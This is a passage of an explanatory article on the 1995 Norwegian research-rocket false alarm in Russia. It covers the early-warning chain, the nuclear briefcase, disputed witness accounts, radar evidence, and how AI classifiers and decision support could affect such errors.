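# The 1995 Norwegian rocket incident and AI in missile early warning

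## How a missile warning travels from a sensor to a head of state

On 25 January 1995, a research rocket set off a false alarm in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights, and it fell into the sea. Norway had sent out a notice beforehand, but the radar operators who detected the rocket most likely never received it, according to the nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. By the best-known account, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase within minutes, though Podvig and some other specialists doubt that it reached the briefcase that day.

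Specialists in nuclear risk still disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. The incident is now also part of a newer debate about artificial intelligence. Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House, who chose it as one of three case studies in nuclear decision-making, expect governments to automate more of missile warning and command. AI that classifies threats or advises commanders could make such errors rarer or harder to catch. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how a warning travels upwards and who can stop a mistake along the way. Russia keeps the details secret, so outsiders have pieced them together from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

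### From the sensor to the General Staff

An early-warning system consists of the radars, satellites and command centres that detect a missile attack before it lands. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how the Soviet Union built its system around two kinds of sensor. Satellites carry infrared detectors that pick up a missile's hot exhaust almost as soon as it leaves the ground. Radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, but they measure its path more accurately, and the paths show how large an attack is. Because the two rely on different physics, a fault or natural phenomenon that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other.

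In the 1990s Russia had both satellite and radar warning for only part of the threat. Its satellites watched the land-based missile fields of the United States and could not detect launches from the sea. If a submarine fired from the Norwegian Sea, the warning would come from radar alone. One of the radars facing that way stood near Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, at one of the first two early-warning sites that the Soviet Union built. Podvig writes that in practice the system had to detect an attack big enough to threaten the country's ability to strike back, and was not required to detect isolated launches. Russia has since put up newer satellites. According to *Early warning*, a page of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, four may have been working in January 2026, which would be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, though reliable detection would probably take ten.

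Computers first processed the data from a signal and, if the result met the software's criteria for a missile, generated an alarm with a grade such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". When the data came from radar alone, the criteria were probably stricter and the tracking time longer, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited.

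The crew on duty could then check the equipment for faults, and satellite crews could also look at the sensor's picture. After the alarm, crews sent their own assessment to the command post of the early-warning army, which added a further assessment and forwarded both to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces. That centre informed the command post of the General Staff, the senior officers who run the Russian armed forces. Top commanders also had terminals called Krokus, which showed the scale of the possible attack and where the warheads would probably fall.

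Officers at several headquarters could often stop a false alarm before it reached political leaders. But if the number of apparent missiles passed a certain minimum, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, and the duty officers would assess it after it had arrived. Faulty software can produce a false alarm about one missile or about hundreds, and the alarm about one would therefore have gone through more human checks on its way up.

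Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer called the national leadership over Kavkaz, a dedicated secure network. Podvig believes the call had to include the president, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff.

### What the Cheget does

Each of those three has a Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase", which is a portable terminal on the Kavkaz network. Kavkaz is part of Kazbek, the larger system that connects everyone involved in commanding the nuclear forces. General Staff officers take the president's terminal wherever the president goes. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Mikhail Tsypkin (2004) translated testimony about the team that went on holiday with the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, just before an attempted coup. The team's nine officers stood a 24-hour watch, three at a time, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from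 Gorbachev's own.

The Cheget's holders use it to confer and to transmit an authorisation, which specialists call the preliminary command. The Cheget itself cannot launch a missile. In peacetime the command system physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects the links so that a launch order could get through. Podvig stresses that leaders would not find this step prohibitively hard to take, because it launches nothing.

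The launch order is a separate message. The General Staff sends it to missile crews, submarines and bombers, with a code that proves it genuine and codes that release the weapons. Russian designers also made the order depend on the warning system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, nobody could send the launch order and its codes until a "missile attack" signal had arrived. A leader who wanted to strike first would have needed the defence minister's help to create that signal manually. This arrangement guards well against a reckless president, but a false alarm that triggers the signal would also make it possible to send the order.

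A president, then, cannot fire missiles without the military, but it is less clear whether the military could fire them without the president. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division that looked after the briefcase, told prosecutors after the 1991 coup that cutting off the president's terminal disabled the whole system. Yuri Maslyukov, who had headed the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, maintained that the General Staff could order a retaliatory strike without presidential authorisation. An unnamed Western analyst quoted in The Moscow Times agreed with him. David Hoffman of The Washington Post also wrote that the General Staff had authority to act alone in some circumstances (reporting placed in the Congressional Record by Senator Roberts, *NATO Expansion*, 1998). Boldyrev may have been describing the normal route, and the others the emergency arrangements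 for when the leaders are dead.

It is also unclear how many of the three must agree. According to Russian Life (2025), the president gives the main authorisation and both other terminals must confirm it. Podvig finds no reliable information about who must take part, but thinks a Soviet leader almost certainly could not give the order alone.

### What leaders wait for before they launch

A state that believes it is under attack has to choose what evidence to wait for before retaliating. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means waiting for the first explosions to confirm the attack, then firing while other warheads are still on their way. Retaliation after ride-out means waiting until the attack is over, then firing whatever weapons survive.

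No warhead explodes in a false alarm, so a false alarm by itself can start a nuclear war only if leaders are prepared to launch on warning.

Authors disagree about Russia's launch policy in the 1990s. Hoffman wrote in 1998 that Russia still held to launch on warning, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also treated it as the main option. Podvig has since come to a different view. In his account, Soviet planners considered launch on warning around 1970 but chose to ride out an attack instead, then moved towards launch under attack in the early 1980s. The move to launch under attack required a huge programme to harden the forces so that a missile could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. If he is right, an alarm from the warning system could have led only to a preliminary command.

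Podvig's case rests largely on interviews and on a book by Valery Yarynich about the command system, because documents are scarce. He also grants that the system technically permitted launch on warning, and a frightened leadership might have departed from the procedure he describes. Russia has since moved its declared policy toward launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the policy is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

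Short flight times create pressure to launch early. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) compared a range of possible attacks. American submarines can fire from positions close to Russia, and their missiles need about 15 minutes or less to arrive. Russian submarines stay farther from the American coast, so their missiles need about 25 minutes. American radars are also better placed. In most of his scenarios, the United States has confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia may detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and may not have confirmation from a second source until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

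The remaining time has to cover checking the alarm, getting three people on the line, explaining the situation, deciding, and sending the order to the silos. Hoffman estimated that a Russian president would have about eight minutes of it. Launch-on-warning procedures therefore have to be "almost automatic", as Podvig wrote in 2002, which leaves little or no time to recognise or correct an error.

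Waiting for an explosion removes the danger from false alarms, but the first warheads may kill the leaders or cut their communications. Soviet engineers therefore let the preliminary command empower a reserve command post to order a launch if it lost contact with the leadership and instruments registered nuclear explosions on the country's territory. One of the post's channels, Perimeter, consists of rockets that fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order to the silos. In the original plan, leaders who received a first warning could have activated Perimeter, and its rockets would then have launched automatically unless somebody cancelled in time. The Soviet Union never deployed that version, partly because the people responsible saw a chance that nobody would be able to stop the algorithm.

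### Two kinds of false alarm, and the missed attack

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none, and it can come about in two quite different ways.

A spurious signal is one that appears when there is no missile or rocket. The best-known example is the Soviet alarm of September 1983, when satellite software mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches. A misidentified object is something real in the air that people or computers mistake for something else, as with the research rocket of 1995.

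The remedies also differ. A second sensor is an excellent test for a spurious signal, because sunlight that dazzles a satellite produces no radar echo. The same test can backfire with a misidentified object. If a satellite and a radar both correctly detect a research rocket, officers may take the agreement as proof of an attack. Information about the object resolves this kind of error, such as a pre-launch notification that tells other states when and where a rocket will fly.

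A missed attack, the opposite of a false alarm, is a real attack that the warning system does not report. Any rule for raising the alarm trades one error against the other. Requiring longer tracking or a second source reduces false alarms but delays the warning of a real attack by minutes. Operators also can't ignore a lone missile, because military planners worry about a precursor strike, a single high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind radars before a larger attack.

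Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Cheget, said that radar operators on duty could be reprimanded for a false, panicky signal but also feared that the threat was real. According to Hoffman, these officers found it safer to pass an uncertain warning upwards than to take the blame for a disaster.

### Where AI could enter the chain

Software has been part of this chain for decades, and a computer algorithm generated the 1983 alarm. AI could take over or add to the work at several points. Near the sensors, it could detect a faint missile track in noisy data. It could then serve as a threat classifier, which assigns a detected object to a category, such as missile or research rocket, usually with a score. Higher up, it could combine a radar track with satellite data and the text of a pre-launch notification. At the General Staff, it could summarize all this in a few lines for a president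 with eight minutes to decide, or recommend a response.

Decision support is software that gathers information, summarises it or recommends a course of action for the person making a decision. Although a person still decides, the higher in the warning chain the software is used, the less of the original evidence its user sees. A satellite officer can look at the image behind an alarm, while a president reading a summary has no such access.

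Three weaknesses matter at all of these points. One is poor calibration, a mismatch between the confidence a system reports and how often it is right. If a classifier labels a hundred objects "missile, 90 per cent" and about ninety are missiles, it is well calibrated. If only fifty are, an officer who takes the number at face value will be wrong five times as often as expected.

Another problem arises when a learned system receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the cases it was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on recordings of missiles and satellites might receive data on the spent stage of a foreign rocket tumbling back into the atmosphere, which resembles nothing in its training data. Unless engineers have given the software a way to answer "unknown", it will still place the object in one of its existing categories, perhaps with a high score. The Chatham House researchers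 consider this a significant challenge because programmers cannot foresee every situation and need systems trained in one environment to keep working in others.

The last weakness is automation bias, the user's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. For example, an officer with a notice of a research launch on the desk might see "ballistic missile" on the screen and pass the alarm up without looking at the notice again.

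Podvig made a related argument in 2006. American operators had good reason to trust their highly capable warning system, so they might not question a false but credible alarm. Russian officers knew that their system was in decline, and he thought their distrust was probably a good thing. He concluded that the American system might raise fewer false alarms and still carry a higher overall risk of a mistaken launch. An earlier memo, Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, supports this by comparing a few incidents. Satellite data helped to expose an American false alarm in 1979, while in similar Soviet cases sceptical operators mostly did so. A few incidents are thin evidence for a claim about how people behave. But if the claim holds, the operators of an AI classifier that ran for years without a false alarm would be badly out of practice at questioning it.

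## What documents and witnesses say happened on 25 January 1995

The Norwegian side of the incident is fairly well documented, but outsiders can read almost no documents from the Russian side. Podvig wrote in 2004 that Russia had never officially disclosed what followed the radar detection, and Chatham House researchers still found few official documents more than 25 years after the event. The most important part of the story, how the alert went from the radar screen to the president, therefore rests on what people told journalists, politicians and researchers, sometimes the next day and sometimes many years later.

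*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, a Scientific American article by Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), includes a minute-by-minute chart that begins with the launch and has Russian officials deciding whether to retaliate. The chart is titled "Timeline for a catastrophe" and labelled an extrapolation from actual events, so it is an argument about what could happen and should not be read as a log.

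### The letter

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry sent a diplomatic note to the embassies in Oslo. Podvig published the text on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005). The ministry announced three launches from Andøya, one of a four-stage Black Brant XII, which caused the alarm, and two of weather rockets. The rockets could fly on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon local time, when conditions suited the scientists. The notice therefore covered 189 hours over 27 mornings for a flight of less than half an hour.

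Most of the note lists the areas where spent stages would fall, so that ships could avoid them. The ministry expected the fourth stage to land near 85°38′ north, between Svalbard and the Pole, within an ellipse 325 nautical miles long. A careful reader could have worked out from these coordinates that the rocket would fly north over the sea, away from Russia. But the ministry did not mention that the rocket would climb to about 1,500 kilometres or that Andøya had never launched anything so large, so an officer reading the note would still have had to guess what the radar would show.

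In the note, the ministry asked the embassies to pass the information to their governments and said that no reply was necessary, so the procedure gave Norway no way to find out whether Moscow had received the message.

Norway also posted a notice on the international network that serves airlines and air traffic control, Higgins wrote nine days after the launch in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, in The Independent. On launch day, the Norwegians announced the exact time and place on shipping radio and told regional air traffic controllers. A Russian scientist was among the visitors to the range that day. According to US European Command (EUCOM), which runs American forces in Europe, its commander, General George Joulwan, knew about the launch and Norway's message to Russia. Nobody has reported that any of these messages reached the Russian radar crews.

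Accounts differ on where the letter got lost. Senator Pat Roberts told the US Senate in 1998 that it "got lost in the mail", though he went on to call the affair a bureaucratic foul-up. Hoffman, whose article Roberts was introducing, wrote that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, although earlier notices had reached the radar crews.

Other authors give more specific but conflicting explanations. According to one account that Chatham House quotes, the Russian foreign ministry never told the General Staff or any other part of the military. But CBS television's *60 Minutes*, as summarised in the World Socialist Web Site's *Near nuclear strike on US revealed* (1998), reported that the letter was lost in the military bureaucracy, which would mean that the armed forces did receive it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, wrote that the information apparently never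 reached the missile force's command centre. Chatham House itself concludes that it is not known whether the letter reached the relevant authorities at all.

When Podvig published the note announcing the launch, he suggested that Russian officials could have registered it and missed its significance. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by January 1995, and operators who expected another small one would have been unprepared for a Black Brant XII. Podvig now thinks it most likely that the radar operators never received the notice, and he treats the rocket's size as a possible contributing cause.

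Faster and more reliable delivery would prevent a repeat if a clerk mislaid the letter, but not if officers had it and expected the wrong thing. In that case, the letter needed to describe what a radar operator would see.

### The flight and the alarm

In Moscow time, which was two hours ahead of Norway, the day went roughly as follows.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January, 09:24 | The rocket lifts off from Andøya | Documented |
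| A few minutes later | At least one Russian radar detects it | Russian commanders confirmed the detection; the time is inferred |
| The next few minutes | A duty officer reports a ballistic missile, and the alarm goes to Moscow | Reported by witnesses |
| Unknown | The alarm reaches the three Chegets | Disputed |
| By about 09:50 | Officers decide that the rocket is harmless | Reported by witnesses; the time is inferred |
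| About 09:47 | The rocket falls into the sea | Documented |
| Afternoon | The news agency Interfax reports that Russian air defences shot down a rocket | Documented |
| Within an hour | Interfax withdraws the story | Documented |
| 26 January | Yeltsin tells journalists that he used his briefcase the day before | He certainly said so; whether he did so is disputed |
| 26 January | Officers demonstrate the Cheget to Yeltsin | Reported second-hand |

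Most accounts credit the detection to the radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The exception is a 2014 article in Krasnaya Zvezda, the Russian army's newspaper, which credits the station at Pechora, farther east. The article was a profile of the Pechora station, so its author had an obvious reason to emphasise the station's role. *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), published by Russia Matters, includes an extract from the article alongside other Russian and Western accounts.

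Both accounts could be right. In 1995 General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, boasted that three tracking stations had followed the rocket. Podvig names the Olenegorsk radar because the trajectory passed through its field of view, and it is the most likely source of the first alarm.

General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces and spoke shortly afterwards, is the best witness to what the operators believed. In remarks that Hoffman quoted, he said an officer on duty had reported a ballistic missile "which started from the Norwegian territory", and that nobody had told them what kind of missile it was or where it was going. Devyanin, who designed the Cheget, similarly described the alert as an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

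Sokolov's account differs somewhat from most popular versions. In Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, for example, the officers feared an attack from American submarines. Sokolov described a crew that placed the launch on land and could not identify the rocket. He spoke after everyone had learned where it came from, so that knowledge may have influenced his account of the first report. Still, the difference matters, because an operator who could not identify the rocket would welcome more information, while one who had mistaken it for a Trident might think that none was needed.

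Two versions of Devyanin's testimony give different reasons why the crew passed the alarm on. Hoffman's version stresses fear, both of a real attack and of blame. The operators remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed beside the Kremlin. The second version comes from *War Scare* (1999), by the former CIA official Peter Pry. In the passage reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), Devyanin says that the officers had no time to consult their superiors, so they followed their instructions, as they had in dozens of drills. The two versions are compatible, but if the second is closer to the truth, the crew's decision involved less judgement than the drama of the incident suggests, and a calmer officer would have sent the same message.

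Nobody has published the time the alarm ended. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that officers assessed the situation within minutes. That year an unnamed officer told the newspaper Izvestia that the trajectory pointed towards Spitsbergen, the main island of Svalbard, and therefore called for no extraordinary action. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government newspaper, wrote in 2020 that people present remembered a crisis of around half an hour. That is longer than the flight, which Higgins put at 23 minutes.

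The rocket had been on the seabed for hours before the public heard anything about it. The head of the Andøya range learned of the supposed attack on Moscow partly from a Norwegian bank, which rang to ask whether he was responsible for a sudden rise in the dollar. Interfax's editor attributed the story that the rocket had been shot down to a senior military source. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in that region, so the report should have looked wrong at once. The first public account was therefore false in its main claim and apparently came from inside the Russian military, which is a good reason for caution about what other military sources said later.

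### The version in which the briefcase lit up

Yeltsin was the first to make the claim. On 26 January, while visiting the provincial city of Lipetsk, he told journalists that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time the day before. He said he had instantly linked up with the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that together they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end".

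No other witness had such good access or spoke so soon, but few had a stronger motive to make the army look good. Russian troops were fighting badly in Chechnya, a region that was trying to break away. Yeltsin himself connected the war to the rocket incident, complaining that the media kept calling the army weak when it had just proved itself. He said that in less than a minute the military knew where the rocket came from, its speed, its path and where it would land.

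That boast undermines the rest of his story, because officers who knew within a minute that the rocket would land in the Arctic Ocean had no reason to alert the president. Higgins also found that Yeltsin and his military had wrongly described the rocket as small, stealthy and hard to detect. It weighed about six tons, carried transmitters and was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya. Yeltsin wondered aloud whether somebody had been testing Russia, though Norway had sent its note a month earlier.

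In the statements that the newspapers printed, Yeltsin claimed to have talked to his commanders and watched a rocket, but not to have considered firing back.

Devyanin gave the fullest account of how the alarm went up the chain of command. In his account, which Hoffman reported in 1998, a duty general saw the radar operators' alert on a Krokus terminal and passed it to the Kavkaz network, which set off all three Chegets. Yeltsin, the defence minister Pavel Grachev and Kolesnikov then followed the flight on their screens. Devyanin knew the equipment very well, and he was not trying to flatter the government, since he told Hoffman how much it disturbed him that a misplaced document could cause such confusion.

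But Hoffman does not explain where Devyanin was that morning or who told him about it. Devyanin's sequence also matches how the system was designed to work, so it could be a report of what happened or an expert's reconstruction, worked backward from Yeltsin's announcement.

Sokov also wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system then automatically sent the alarm to the briefcase. He had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he was not reporting from inside the government. Automatic transmission also conflicts with the 2001 book that Podvig edited. If the book is right, only an alarm about more than a minimum number of missiles could skip the human checks, so an alarm about a single rocket should have gone through them.

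Pry's book did the most to establish the incident's reputation. He called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" because, he argued, no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened the briefcase in earnest. His ranking depends on that claim, but Pry was not a witness either and relied on the same statements by Yeltsin and Devyanin.

R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, was the best-placed source outside Russia. He told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, short of a full strategic alert but at least "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Woolsey had left the agency two weeks before the launch, though he may have learned more from former colleagues. His description is consistent with the president phoning his generals, but also with half an hour of increased activity at a warning headquarters.

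### The version in which it did not

Within days, some Western military observers in Moscow told Higgins that Yeltsin might have made up the briefcase story. On 27 January the newspaper Kommersant argued that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power and that the Norwegian rocket was useful for a propaganda counter-offensive.

Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He found it "quite plausible" that somebody staged the briefcase scene for the president the next day.

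In his 2025 paper Podvig gives two main reasons. First, no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that the terminals came on that day. He cites a report by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas on an oral-history workshop that revisited the incident twenty years later. Second, there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on 26 January. Podvig cites a message that Bruce Blair sent him in January 2014. Blair was the lead author of the Scientific American article with the catastrophe timeline, and in 1998 he was still telling Hoffman that a signal had gone out to raise the readiness of the strategic forces. Evidence for the less alarming version is somewhat more credible coming through him, because he had supported the more alarming one. However, Podvig does not reproduce the message, so readers cannot tell who told Blair.

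Podvig was not a witness. The people who reassured him "had actual knowledge of the way the system works", in his words, but that does not mean they knew what it did on 25 January 1995. The same objection applies to Devyanin. Podvig has also changed his mind. In his 2004 memo, he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as benign. This suggests that he did not start out wanting to play the incident down, and that the evidence is thin enough for a careful specialist to reach either conclusion.

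In August 1997 Izvestia reported another motive, this one among officers lower down the hierarchy. Its reporter Viktor Litovkin, citing "well-informed sources", wrote that the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces had stood to gain control of missile defence units at the time of the launch, and that the officers who would have lost out could use the rocket to show Yeltsin how much he needed them and so delay the reform. The missile forces did take over parts of the warning system between 1997 and 1999, so the services were still settling the dispute when the article appeared, and Litovkin's sources may well have belonged to one side of it.

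These motives are weak evidence that the alarm was invented. A president embarrassed by Chechnya would have wanted to announce that he had used the briefcase whether or not the alarm had reached him, and officers in rival services could have exploited a real alert as easily as an invented one. Even a demonstration on 26 January would not rule out a real alarm on the 25th, because a president who had just used the terminal for the first time might want someone to explain it to him.

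Chatham House leaves open whether Yeltsin became involved immediately, later the same day or only after the fact. An aide could also have told him about the rocket by telephone, and he could have exaggerated the call when he spoke in Lipetsk.

On balance, Podvig's version fits the procedures better. A single object had to pass several human checks, and the flight lasted 23 minutes. Yeltsin was the only person who claimed firsthand that the briefcase came on, and he got other checkable facts wrong in the same week. This makes Podvig's version more probable but does not prove it.

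### How close Russia came to launching

The most alarming claims are about what Yeltsin was about to do. According to the World Socialist Web Site's summary, *60 Minutes* told its viewers in 1998 that he and his aides were barely two minutes from ordering a retaliatory strike. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" Yeltsin's senior officers advised him that he had to launch. HISTORY.com's *Russia activates its nuclear command systems for the first time* (2010) says the Russian command estimated that the missile was only minutes from Moscow.

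These claims are poorly sourced. Hoffman, who spoke to far more of the people involved than most later writers, concluded that "little is known about what Yeltsin said". The Russians who spoke on the record, including Yeltsin, Sokolov and Devyanin, described an alert and a conversation, but none of them said in published remarks that anyone advised a launch. The detail about Moscow also looks like a distortion. Devyanin's five or six minutes was the time the missile would have needed to reach the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases nuclear submarines, and the alert gave no destination.

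The evidence that forces went on alert is mixed. Blair reported a signal to raise combat readiness, while Sokov heard that the alert never reached the launch teams at missile bases. EUCOM's page says submarine commanders prepared for nuclear retaliation, and Smithsonian magazine repeats this as fact. The page is a weak source for the claim, since it also says the news came out a week later, when Interfax had reported the launch, inaccurately, that same afternoon. Its headline says Russia "almost launches" an attack, but the text concedes that reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close.

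Podvig's strongest argument is that very little could have followed even if the first version is right and all three Chegets lit up. Under the procedure he describes, the most Yeltsin, Grachev and Kolesnikov could have done was send the preliminary command, and he notes that no account of the incident has them doing even that.

The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions, which a research rocket could not cause. Even a real explosion would not have triggered an automatic response. Citing a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet forces, Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have responded to a single missile or detonation because they would probably have thought it was an accident.

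Podvig also argues that Soviet planners could wait rather than launch at once for fear of losing their missiles. One document from the period assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Asked to rate the danger of the 1995 incident, he gave it 3 out of 10 and called several Cold War cases far more serious.

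If Podvig is right, "two minutes from ordering a strike" cannot be literally true. At worst, Yeltsin might have been two minutes from a step that would not itself launch any missiles. Some of the most senior Russian specialists agreed that the danger was small. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a leading military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger, "none at all", and that no leader would decide to launch over one missile. Dvorkin had a professional interest in making Russian command look sound, so his word alone would not carry much weight, but Podvig's argument is based on procedure and does not depend on it.

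Russian planners feared even a single missile, because a precursor strike needs only one. Western officials told Hoffman that this fear may have influenced the general who passed the alarm on. In a Russian newspaper article published in 2018, 23 years after the incident, Mikhail Rodkin wrote that the military was studying that scenario at the time, and that Yeltsin did not hurry when offered the option to retaliate. The article is one of the few Russian sources to mention such an offer.

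The fear of a precursor strike explains why the alarm might be passed up the chain of command, but not how a launch would follow. A precursor strike ends in a nuclear explosion, and this rocket fell into the sea. The scenario would have seemed confirmed only if something else had gone wrong at the same moment, such as a radar breaking down for unrelated reasons.

Podvig's case is weaker here because he describes the procedure as its designers intended it. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the officers around a frightened president would have insisted on following the rules.

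The more careful of the worried experts found the incident troubling even if Yeltsin was never about to launch. Blair told Hoffman that it mattered because the confusion came in the very minutes when a president would have to decide whether to launch on warning. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, was struck that people were on such high alert when there was no crisis, and asked what the same event would be like at a time of real tension.

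In 2004 Podvig argued that Russia would make launch on warning its main response only when it had additional reasons to expect an attack, as in a serious crisis. Russia had no such reasons in January 1995. In 1994, according to Chatham House, it had agreed with the United States, and then with Britain, to stop aiming missiles at each other. Podvig's score of 3 out of 10 is therefore for a false alarm in a calm year, and we can't tell from it what the same rocket would score during a confrontation.

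### What testimony can settle

Witnesses on both sides of the dispute agree on the lower half of the warning chain, and it would be unreasonable to doubt them on this part. A radar detected the rocket, the radar crew could not identify it and reported a possible ballistic missile, and the report reached a headquarters in Moscow. Sokolov, who was responsible for the radars, said so within days, and neither Podvig nor Dvorkin denies it.

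Counting the accounts does not help with the upper half, because so many of them share an origin. In 2014 Krasnaya Zvezda and a military weekly, Voenno-promyshlennyy kur'er, each published an article on the incident. The passages that Russia Matters translates from them contain the same sentence, word for word, about a risk of nuclear strikes between Russia and the United States. Oleg Falichev, who wrote the second article, was also one of the journalists quoted in Pry's book in the 1990s. Versions of the story in a Russian military newspaper, an American book and a museum's website may therefore all come from one source.

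New documents could still change part of this account. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has collected Norwegian archival records for the Oslo Nuclear Project, which uses them in a classroom simulation of how officials in Oslo, Brussels and Moscow handled the incident. Such records can show what Norway sent and what Russian diplomats answered, and may eventually narrow down where the letter stopped. They are unlikely to show whether three terminals came on in Moscow. The General Staff's duty log for that morning might show that, if it survives, but Russia has not released it.

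## Why the research rocket looked like a missile: the flight and radar evidence

Witnesses agree that a Russian radar crew detected an object it could not identify. Outsiders can check much of the explanation, because the rocket's performance, its flight plan and the positions of the Russian radars are public.

### The rocket

The Black Brant XII is a Canadian-designed sounding rocket, which climbs into space and falls back without entering orbit. It is about 15 metres tall and has four solid-fuel stages, the lowest of which is the booster of a retired American naval missile. On this flight it carried instruments to study a stream of charged particles that rises from the upper atmosphere near Svalbard. Most accounts put its highest point, or apogee, at 1,453 kilometres, while NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)* puts it at nearly 1,500.

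The Black Brant XII would be easy to tell apart from a Trident D-5, the larger of the two Trident missiles that American submarines carried in 1995, if the two were side by side. The D-5 is slightly shorter but more than two metres wide, and at nearly 60 tons it weighs about ten times as much.

The rocket of 25 January was larger than the ones Andøya had launched before. The range had been launching sounding rockets since August 1962 (Thrane, 2018), and a Norwegian embassy spokesman, baffled by the Russian reaction, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that "missiles are going up and going down all the time." A two-stage Black Brant needs a speed of roughly 2.4 kilometres per second to climb to about 300 kilometres, and it is back on the ground in under nine minutes. The January rocket was twice as fast and stayed up nearly three times as long.

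### What the radar could measure

A radar measures an object's distance and direction, and repeated measurements give its speed and path. According to Podvig, the radar at Olenegorsk used a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres. Its two antenna faces, each 200 metres by 20, together covered 60 degrees of the horizon. It could steer its beam sideways but not up and down.

The upper stages of the Black Brant were less than half a metre wide, much smaller than the radar's wavelength, so the radar could not image them. Wright (2015) likewise explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that Russian operators could learn where the stages were and how fast they moved, but not how big they were.

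The position readings were coarse too. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. For Olenegorsk this gives about half a degree from side to side and about five degrees from top to bottom. Andøya is about 730 kilometres away, where the beam was 5 to 7 kilometres wide and 55 to 75 kilometres tall. Operators can locate a strong echo more precisely by finding the centre of the beam, but only after several readings.

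They also could not see the launch. Because the Earth curves, a rocket above Andøya has to climb to about 40 kilometres before it is in line of sight from Olenegorsk. If the usable part of the radar beam began four degrees above the horizon, the rocket would have had to reach about 95 kilometres.

The same geometry helps with the dispute over which station raised the alarm. Olenegorsk probably detected the rocket first, because Podvig's figures put Andøya well inside the field of view of its western face. The Pechora radar, much farther east, could not have detected the rocket until it was about 260 kilometres up. The rocket would have left Olenegorsk's field of view at about the latitude of Svalbard, but Pechora faced almost due north and could have followed the rest of the flight.

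### How the stages matched a Trident

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give the main technical reconstruction in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. They compared the flight of the Black Brant with those of both types of Trident to work out which parts would have risen above the radar's horizon. The two lowest stages never did, but the third stage burned out below the horizon and its momentum carried it into view.

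| What the radar could pick up | On the Black Brant XII | On a Trident |
|---|---|---|
| A spent motor trailing behind | Third stage | First stage |
| A motor still burning | Fourth stage | Second stage |
| A small object breaking away | Nosecone | Nosecone |

The heights and speeds in each row were similar, and the spent motor trailed at about the same distance as a Trident's would. The three-stage missile and the four-stage rocket produced nearly the same set of echoes because the part of the flight in which they differed most was below the radar's horizon.

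Forden and colleagues call it a "near certainty" that Russian engineers had programmed the radar's computers to raise an alarm on these signs. Wright goes further, writing that a computer compared the data with a stored database and identified the rocket as a Trident. Neither article cites anyone who had seen the software. Wright refers to a technical analysis without presenting his own, and he describes the same matches as Forden and colleagues, so the two articles should not count as separate confirmation.

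The testimony also fits Wright's version poorly. According to General Sokolov, the duty officer reported a ballistic missile of unknown type. Software that had identified a Trident would presumably have shown the officer the type. A simpler program that flagged anything that flew like a ballistic missile would fit both the reconstruction and Sokolov's account. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Sokolov as saying that civilian and nuclear launches look practically the same in their early phase.

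### Why flying away from Russia did not clear it

If the alarm had concerned an ordinary warhead, the rocket's northward course should have ended the matter quickly.

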